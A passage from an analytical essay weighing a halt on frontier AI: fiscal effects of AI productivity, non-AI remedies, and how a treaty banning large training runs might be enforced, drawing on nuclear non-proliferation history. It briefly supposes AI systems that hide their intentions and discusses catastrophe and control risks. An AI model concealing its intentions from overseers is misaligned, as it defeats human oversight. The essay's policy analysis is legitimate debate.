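According to Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*, these effects cancel between half and two-thirds of the improvement. The 2036 deficit is officially projected to be 6.7 percent of output, so AI would reduce it to between 4 and 5 percent. Longer lives are a cost only to the budget, and most people would want them anyway.

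The Budget Lab at Yale was slightly more hopeful. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt would level off as a share of the economy in the lab's best case, in which productivity grows quickly without mass unemployment. The 2035 deficit would be 3.7 percent of output instead of 6.2 percent.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) looked 30 years ahead. Their scenarios differ in how much AI adds to yearly productivity growth and in who receives the extra income.

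| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 175% |
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, with or without job losses | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from investments only | 126% |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from wages and investments | 81% |

Debt ends up below today's level only in the last case. Doubling the productivity gain from 0.5 points to 1 point does not improve the budget if all the new income goes to investors, because the government taxes that income so lightly.

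Even these improvements depend on politicians restraining spending. In the first AI scenario, debt is 39 points lower than it would otherwise be, and 30 of those come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions would fall behind wages, and defence and education would take a smaller share of output. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has usually kept revenue and most kinds of spending fairly stable relative to output. If it did so again, it would spend much of the gain. AI would therefore solve the debt problem only if politicians showed some of the restraint that Musk says they lack.

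The same scenario suggests why he can support a slowdown without losing most of the saving. The yearly saving grows fairly steadily, so the total saved grows roughly with the square of time. If the AI boom started two years later, the total saving by 2056 would fall from 39 points to about 34.

### Raising taxes and cutting spending

Auerbach and Gale calculate that tax rises or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of output, starting in 2027, would leave debt in 2056 at its present level. That is about $707 billion a year, or 14 percent of all federal tax revenue. The amount would be larger if Congress renewed its temporary tax cuts, as it usually does. All American taxes together come to about 25 percent of output, compared with an average of about 34 percent in the rich countries of the OECD, so the United States could make the whole adjustment through tax rises and still tax below that average.

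Musk objects that politicians will never do it, and the recent record supports him. Official projections show new laws reducing revenue by $4.9 trillion between 2026 and 2035. But Congress has acted before. In 1983, with Social Security's trust fund months from running out, it raised payroll taxes and the retirement age. It passed large deficit-reduction laws in 1990 and 1993, and, with help from the dot-com boom, the budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001. Canada turned a federal deficit of more than 5 percent of output into a surplus in about four years in the 1990s, mostly by cutting spending.

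Legislatures can cut deficits, though they tend to wait until a crisis is close. Social Security's fund is again due to run out, this time in 2032. Stan reports that Musk himself told Isaacson cuts could happen if President Trump made them his main goal. Tax rises and spending cuts are therefore an unpopular substitute for AI, but the "No substitute" premise requires that there be no substitute at all.

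### Aguirre's tools

Lovins asked what people wanted energy for, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks a similar question about AI. In *Close the Gates* (2024), he proposed a fixed limit, near the level of GPT-4, on the computing power used to train any one model. He argued that people could get nearly everything they really want from AI within that limit.

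*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's later essay *Keep The Future Human*, explains which systems he would allow. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and very high ability. "Tool AI" has one or two of these properties. A program that plays Go better than any human is highly capable but can do nothing else, and a chatbot can answer questions on every subject without acting on its own. Developers could also join several tools into a larger system, as long as people could follow what each part was doing.

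Aguirre also listed the goals that might need something stronger, and sorted them by risk:

- Curing most diseases, reversing ageing and developing fusion power would be good almost without qualification. The only question is whether having them sooner is worth the danger.
- Redesigned organisms, molecular manufacturing, uploaded minds and exotic physics could be as dangerous as AI itself.
- Superhuman advice and planning would in practice mean AI telling people what to do.

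He added power over other people, which he thinks is what the companies racing to build superintelligence are really after.

Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without superhuman AI and calls this "a real cost". But he says that if humanity waits until it can build such systems safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. That is true only if the delay is short, because at today's death rate about 620 million people would die in ten years.

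Deciding where to put the limit is harder than it looked in 2024. Models have since become much more capable and now work on their own for long periods, so the best of them arguably combine all three properties. Aguirre's proposed limit would rule out some of their benefits, such as Mythos Preview's help in finding software flaws, although the same ability makes such a model dangerous in the hands of criminals.

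Tools may also bring less growth than replacements would. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) argues that a machine that replaces a worker raises productivity more than one that helps the worker, because it frees the worker entirely for another job. This is right if the other jobs exist. Otherwise the result is closer to the Brookings scenario with 6 million fewer people working.

### What existing and specialised systems can do

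A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, is good evidence for Aguirre's view. Radiologists who used a specialised AI system to read breast scans found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do. The system cannot hold a conversation or escape human control.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a deadly lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib. In a trial of 71 patients, reported in 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial was small, and the drug needs larger ones before doctors can prescribe it. A more intelligent AI could not make patients' lungs respond faster. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and a more intelligent AI might better predict which ones will, so companies could drop them earlier.

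Specialised systems have done very well on well-defined scientific problems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Aguirre notes that it used about 100,000 times less computing than GPT-4. General models are probably more useful for research that combines several fields or starts without anyone knowing what to look for. Frontier AI is least needed for energy, because solar panels and batteries are already cheap and getting cheaper.

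Growth is the hardest benefit to judge. People using existing AI tools finish tasks such as writing, programming and translation 15 to more than 50 percent faster, according to the trials reviewed in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). But faster work does not always lead to more finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI, and the number of code changes they proposed did double. However, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

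This can happen because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes up a share *s* of that work, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then becomes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/2.8) times as fast, which equals 1.3 if *s* is about 36 percent. At that share, even a model that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56 percent, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it.

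Supporters of a halt can use this result, because companies could get much more from today's models by reorganising the rest of the work, and could keep doing so throughout a halt. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect existing generative AI to raise productivity, but note that economies have always taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. Supporters of frontier AI can reply that a stronger model would take over the testing and the decisions as well.

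American productivity has been growing almost as fast as in Yale's best case, which assumed 2.5 percent a year. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts the actual rate since 2022 at 2.4 percent, up from 1.3 percent before the pandemic. CSIS doubts that AI is the main cause, and if that's right, the country has found another source of growth. If AI is the main cause, existing models are already valuable. But the boom may fade, especially if part of it depends on investment that a halt would stop.

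A lasting increase of this kind would be modest but useful. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), the economist Chad Syverson calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year would make people about 7 percent richer after a decade than they would otherwise be. Avoiding stagnation takes much less than doubling the economy every few years, which would require something far beyond today's models.

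### Remedies without frontier AI

Musk worries about debt, but Alexander's list of dangers began with engineered pandemics. Many defences against pandemics work even if nobody knows which germ is coming. Governments can store reusable respirators, filter the air in public buildings, test sewage for unfamiliar viruses and make companies check orders for synthetic DNA. They can do all of this without a better AI model, but the money is often missing. In 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, and Congress provided little of it. In 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million.

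Falling birth rates have no proven remedy. After years of heavy spending, South Korea's fertility rate rose from 0.72 children per woman in 2023 to about 0.80 in 2025, still far too low to keep the population steady. Governments have had more success adjusting to an older population. Denmark, for example, passed a law in 2025 that will raise its retirement age to 70 in 2040. Because the danger takes generations to arrive, slow remedies are less of a problem than they would be against a pandemic.

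Ordinary medicine has also helped raise average life expectancy worldwide, from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 in 2023. Treatments for ageing itself are at a much earlier stage. In 2025 researchers reported that a combination of two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, lengthened the lives of mice by about 30 percent, but nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people. Scientists have spent about a decade trying to fund a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in 3,000 older people. The trial would cost less than many AI companies spend in a week. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment would justify a much longer delay to superintelligence, so the neglect of this research should concern people on both sides of the debate.

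More radically, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using biotechnology to make humans more intelligent, so that they could eventually work out how to build superintelligence safely. The methods available now are weak. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos, using the genetic predictions of the time, would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictions would increase the gain and gene editing might increase it much more, but the children would still need more than 20 years to grow up and become researchers. At Alexander's level of background risk, a delay that long is no better than building superintelligence at once, though at a tenth of that risk there is plenty of time.

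Thiel, who thinks AI is almost the only technology still advancing, could say that this list proves his point, because it's full of things that governments have failed to fund or that scientists have not yet made work. Opponents of a halt can add that a society frightened enough to ban AI would probably ban the alternatives too. That is a strong objection to enhancing intelligence, since many countries already ban the use of edited embryos. It hardly applies to air filters, taxes or a trial of metformin, which are legal everywhere and mainly need funding. These would also take less political effort than stopping AI worldwide, so a world that managed the halt could probably manage them too.

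### How good a substitute has to be

A substitute for AI only has to make the harm of going without AI smaller than the harm AI risks causing. It doesn't have to do everything that AI might do, which plainly nothing else could.

If the chance of a permanent catastrophe is *H* without superintelligence and *p* with it, other remedies are good enough if together they remove a share of *H* greater than 1 − *p*/*H*. On the more pessimistic reading of Alexander's figures, *H* is 32 percent and *p* is 20 percent, so the remedies would have to remove about 38 percent of the danger. Most of that danger would come from engineered pandemics, so good defences against them might be enough. On the milder reading, *H* is 9.5 percent, which is less than *p*, so the remedies would not have to remove any.

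Partial remedies also help people who want to build superintelligence eventually. In the timing model, with safety progress of 5 percent a year, halving Alexander's background risk would lengthen the best wait from 10 years to about 23. It would raise the chance of survival from 82 percent to about 87 percent.

The claim that nothing can substitute for frontier AI is hardest to refute for someone who cares only about people alive now. If superintelligence would give each of them 1,400 more years, then even with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone it would offer an average of 1,120 years, which no ordinary medicine will match. If it would only raise their remaining years from 40 to 60, the same risk would bring the average down to 48, and ordinary medicine would have to add just eight years to match it. But with the larger gain, people who survived a short delay would still get nearly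 all of the 1,400 years, so medicine would only have to keep them alive until somebody could build superintelligence more safely.

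## Would enforcing a halt cause violence of its own?

Taxes, ordinary medicine and existing AI might make a halt bearable, but somebody would still have to enforce it. Thiel expects violence from people fighting over an economy that no longer grows. Governments could also cause violence if they needed police, sanctions and armies to stop people from building AI.

Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil argued about this 25 years ago. In April 2000 Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in Wired about engineered germs, intelligent robots and molecule-sized machines, all of which might one day copy themselves. He thought they would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because a small group could make them without rare materials or large factories. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that scientists would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He expected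 this to require inspections on a scale nobody had tried, and expected people to resist the loss of privacy.

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil, an inventor known for his optimism about technology, agreed about the dangers but disagreed about the remedy. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that scientists were giving up engineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same methods. He thought abandoning whole fields would be economic suicide for a country, and that terrorists and other irresponsible people would continue the research in secret. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop such technologies, and that even this would probably fail.

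He did accept narrower limits, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One was a proposed ban on building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Another was a design in which each machine had to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so he too was willing to give up some privacy.

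In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, both men rejected Joy's proposal, but for different reasons. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, thought people were so bad at predicting where technologies would lead that they should not give one up because of a prediction. His point applies equally to predictions that giving up a technology would bring collapse.

A ban on training the largest AI models falls between Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's. It would leave most computing alone but stop the main line of progress in a whole field. Kurzweil's worry about secret research applies less to AI than to germs, at least for now, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre.

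### Cheaper computing, stricter enforcement

Matthew Barnett, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that this advantage would not last. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, he thought a pause might drag on indefinitely until it either broke down or needed increasingly harsh international pressure. He gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany's permanent closure of its older reactors began as a three-month suspension. An AI pause could also become permanent if developers had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove this about a system that might hide its intentions.

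The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made computing ten times as expensive, it would take 3.3 halvings, or about eight years, for the price to fall back to its earlier level. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed to train image-recognition programs to a given standard halved every nine months. If both trends continued, they would cancel the ban's effect in about two years.

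To prevent this, governments would have to restrict chips and also research, much of which consists of people testing and publishing ideas. Any country could become very rich by breaking the halt, much as tax havens profit from other countries' high taxes. Barnett thought a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. Bostrom once imagined an extreme version, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officers can watch for forbidden work. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence fell far short of that.

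The two-year figure assumes that chips and algorithms would keep improving at their old rate, which is unlikely if governments restrict research and companies can no longer sell better models. Still, enforcement would get harder with time. Alexander thought a total stop might last a few decades before people could train cutting-edge systems on laptops. With his own figures, the timing model gives an optimal wait of about 10 years, which governments could probably enforce without intruding into people's homes. The 54-year wait, which follows from a lower background risk, might require such intrusion.

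### Countries inside and outside the agreement

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause could lead to war between states. She expected some governments to refuse to join and to use the pause to catch up, with the least cautious researchers working for laboratories in those countries. The participating countries would be tempted to attack the others before their research went too far, and might also fight one another over when to lift the pause.

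Belrose quoted Yudkowsky as an example of this temptation. Yudkowsky's essay for TIME in March 2023 responded to an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and lower the legal limit on training as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, and that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

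Some of his critics have since accused him of wanting to drop nuclear bombs on data centres, which he never proposed. Two days after the essay appeared, he explained that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He had in mind the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike.

A reader of the essay's copy on the EA Forum, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty does not count as enforcing the treaty. Yudkowsky agreed that most treaties bind only their members and that his proposal was extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

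Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguished such attacks from the lawful use of force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying the rules. He argued that attacking one person or company would not stop AI, because others would buy the chips and carry on. A reader replied that some governments use force unpredictably too.

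Yudkowsky gave the example of using lawful force against a secret North Korean data centre. He said the United States and China should tell North Korea plainly to shut it down, and destroy it with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since its leaders would know how that would end. He may be right, but millions of people in Seoul and Tokyo would be in danger if he were wrong.

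### Inspectors before missiles

Later treaty proposals include many more measures to try before a missile strike. Scher and colleagues would require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first, and would rely more on tamper-resistant devices inside them once engineers had developed these. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Treaty members could demand inspections of suspicious sites and impose economic sanctions on countries that refused to cooperate.

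Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. Small-scale cheating would therefore be slow, and the treaty would not affect owners of ordinary computers. But if algorithms became ten times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks, so the treaty would also ban some research on algorithms.

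The supply of advanced chips is easy to monitor because few companies are involved. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, and it depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Critics reply that a determined government could spread training across many ordinary servers, which would be much harder to find. That would be slow and inefficient today, but it could become practical as methods improve.

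Force would remain the last resort. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might pursue superintelligence even if most understood the danger, so a treaty would need enforcement. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher described measures against violators ranging from sanctions to destroying their infrastructure. He cited arms treaties and the CFC ban as precedents for parts of the plan, but warned his audience not to think of the whole plan as normal.

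### Weak treaties and world governments

Belrose also feared that a global pause might work too well. She thought it would probably need a world government, which could then become a permanent tyranny. Alexander called it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". He argued that treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign them or they don't work, as with the Kyoto agreement on climate change. He also doubted that voters who dislike AI would still support a ban once it threatened their laptops or handed their country's sovereignty to the United Nations.

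His answer makes tyranny look less likely, but it also gives supporters of a halt less reason to expect it to last. In the same debate, David Manheim defended the middle ground. He thought most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims, and noted that none had led to global tyranny. He cited the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war. The pact failed to prevent the Second World War. Its defenders credit it with helping to make conquest illegal, but a benefit that came so late would be little use against superintelligence.

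Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause succeeded, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1 or 2 percent. In the timing model, if AI risk starts at 20 percent, the 54-year wait raises the chance of survival from 80 to 95 percent. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the wait is then worthwhile only when the chance of tyranny is below about 16 percent. If AI risk starts at 2 percent, that limit falls to about 0.1 percent. So given Belrose's low estimate of AI risk, her conclusion holds even if she greatly overestimates the chance of tyranny.

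Her figure of 30 to 40 percent needs much more support than the history of treaties provides. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is greater without it, because governments could use advanced AI for surveillance and repression.

### What non-proliferation prevented, and what it cost

Yudkowsky answers the fear that enforcing a halt would lead to tyranny by pointing to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop it. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Nine countries have it today, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry ever deals with an inspector.

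Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) is more critical of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that four more countries have acquired the bomb since it came into force. The four are India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, although South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The article gives most of the credit for restraint to American promises to defend allies. But promises, threats and treaties often worked together. When South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States threatened to withdraw its support, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. Argentina and Brazil, former rivals, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and neither case involved fighting.

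Enforcement has been much more violent in the Middle East. Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor killed 11 people. Yudkowsky thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the strike instead led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. If so, the attack drove the work underground, as Kurzweil would have predicted. Inspectors found and dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

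The United Nations kept sanctions on Iraq until 2003, largely to make it prove that it had disarmed, and ordinary Iraqis became much poorer. The United States and its allies then invaded, partly because they believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Inspectors had reported finding no evidence of this, and the belief turned out to be false. The research group Iraq Body Count has recorded around 200,000 civilian deaths from violence since the invasion.

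Iran's nuclear programme has led to sabotage and war. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of the programme's centrifuges around 2010, apparently without killing anyone. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran during a 12-day war that killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. The programme was also one of the reasons for the 2026 war that closed the Strait of Hormuz.

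It's hard to say whether all this was worth it, because nobody knows how many nuclear wars a world with 20 nuclear powers would have had. One such war could easily have killed more people than all the conflicts fought over proliferation combined. But the invasion of Iraq did not prevent a bomb, since there was no programme to stop. Poor information would also make a halt on AI more violent to enforce, because a government that cannot tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may attack a harmless one. Good inspections would therefore protect suspected countries as well as everyone else.

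Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in ways that make a ban on AI harder. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a post on LessWrong, points out that companies never sold nuclear bombs for profit, whereas AI has many peaceful uses. The danger of superintelligence is abstract, and so harder to understand than the danger of a bomb that destroys a city. The countries that suffered military attacks over their nuclear programmes did not yet have nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have them. Neither could safely bomb the other's data centres, so a treaty would depend on both wanting it.

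### War without a treaty

An unrestrained race could also cause war. Scher and colleagues warn that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by helping one country find another's hidden missiles. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might strike first. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes how AI may already be making war more likely through arms races, miscalculation, and events that move too fast for people to think.

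Attacks on data centres are possible without a treaty too. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that major powers would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world with AI. These powers would probably start with cyberattacks, but could go on to bomb data centres. Under a treaty, governments would at least know in advance which projects others would not tolerate, and inspectors could check for them.

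The timing model can count violence caused by enforcement as extra yearly background risk. If enforcing a halt added a 0.1 percent chance of permanent catastrophe each year, the best wait would shrink from 54 years to 36. Humanity's chance of survival would fall from 95 to 91 percent, still well above the 80 percent from building superintelligence at once. If enforcement added 1 percent a year, the best wait would be less than three years and would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.2 percentage points.

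An added risk of 1 percent a year would be extraordinarily high, because few wars could permanently ruin humanity. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would add almost nothing to this calculation if the survivors recovered. The danger of such a war would still be reason enough to try almost anything else before bombing a nuclear power's data centre. The comparison should also include the wars that a race to build AI might cause. If a treaty prevented more wars than its enforcement caused, it would lower the background risk, and humanity could safely wait longer.
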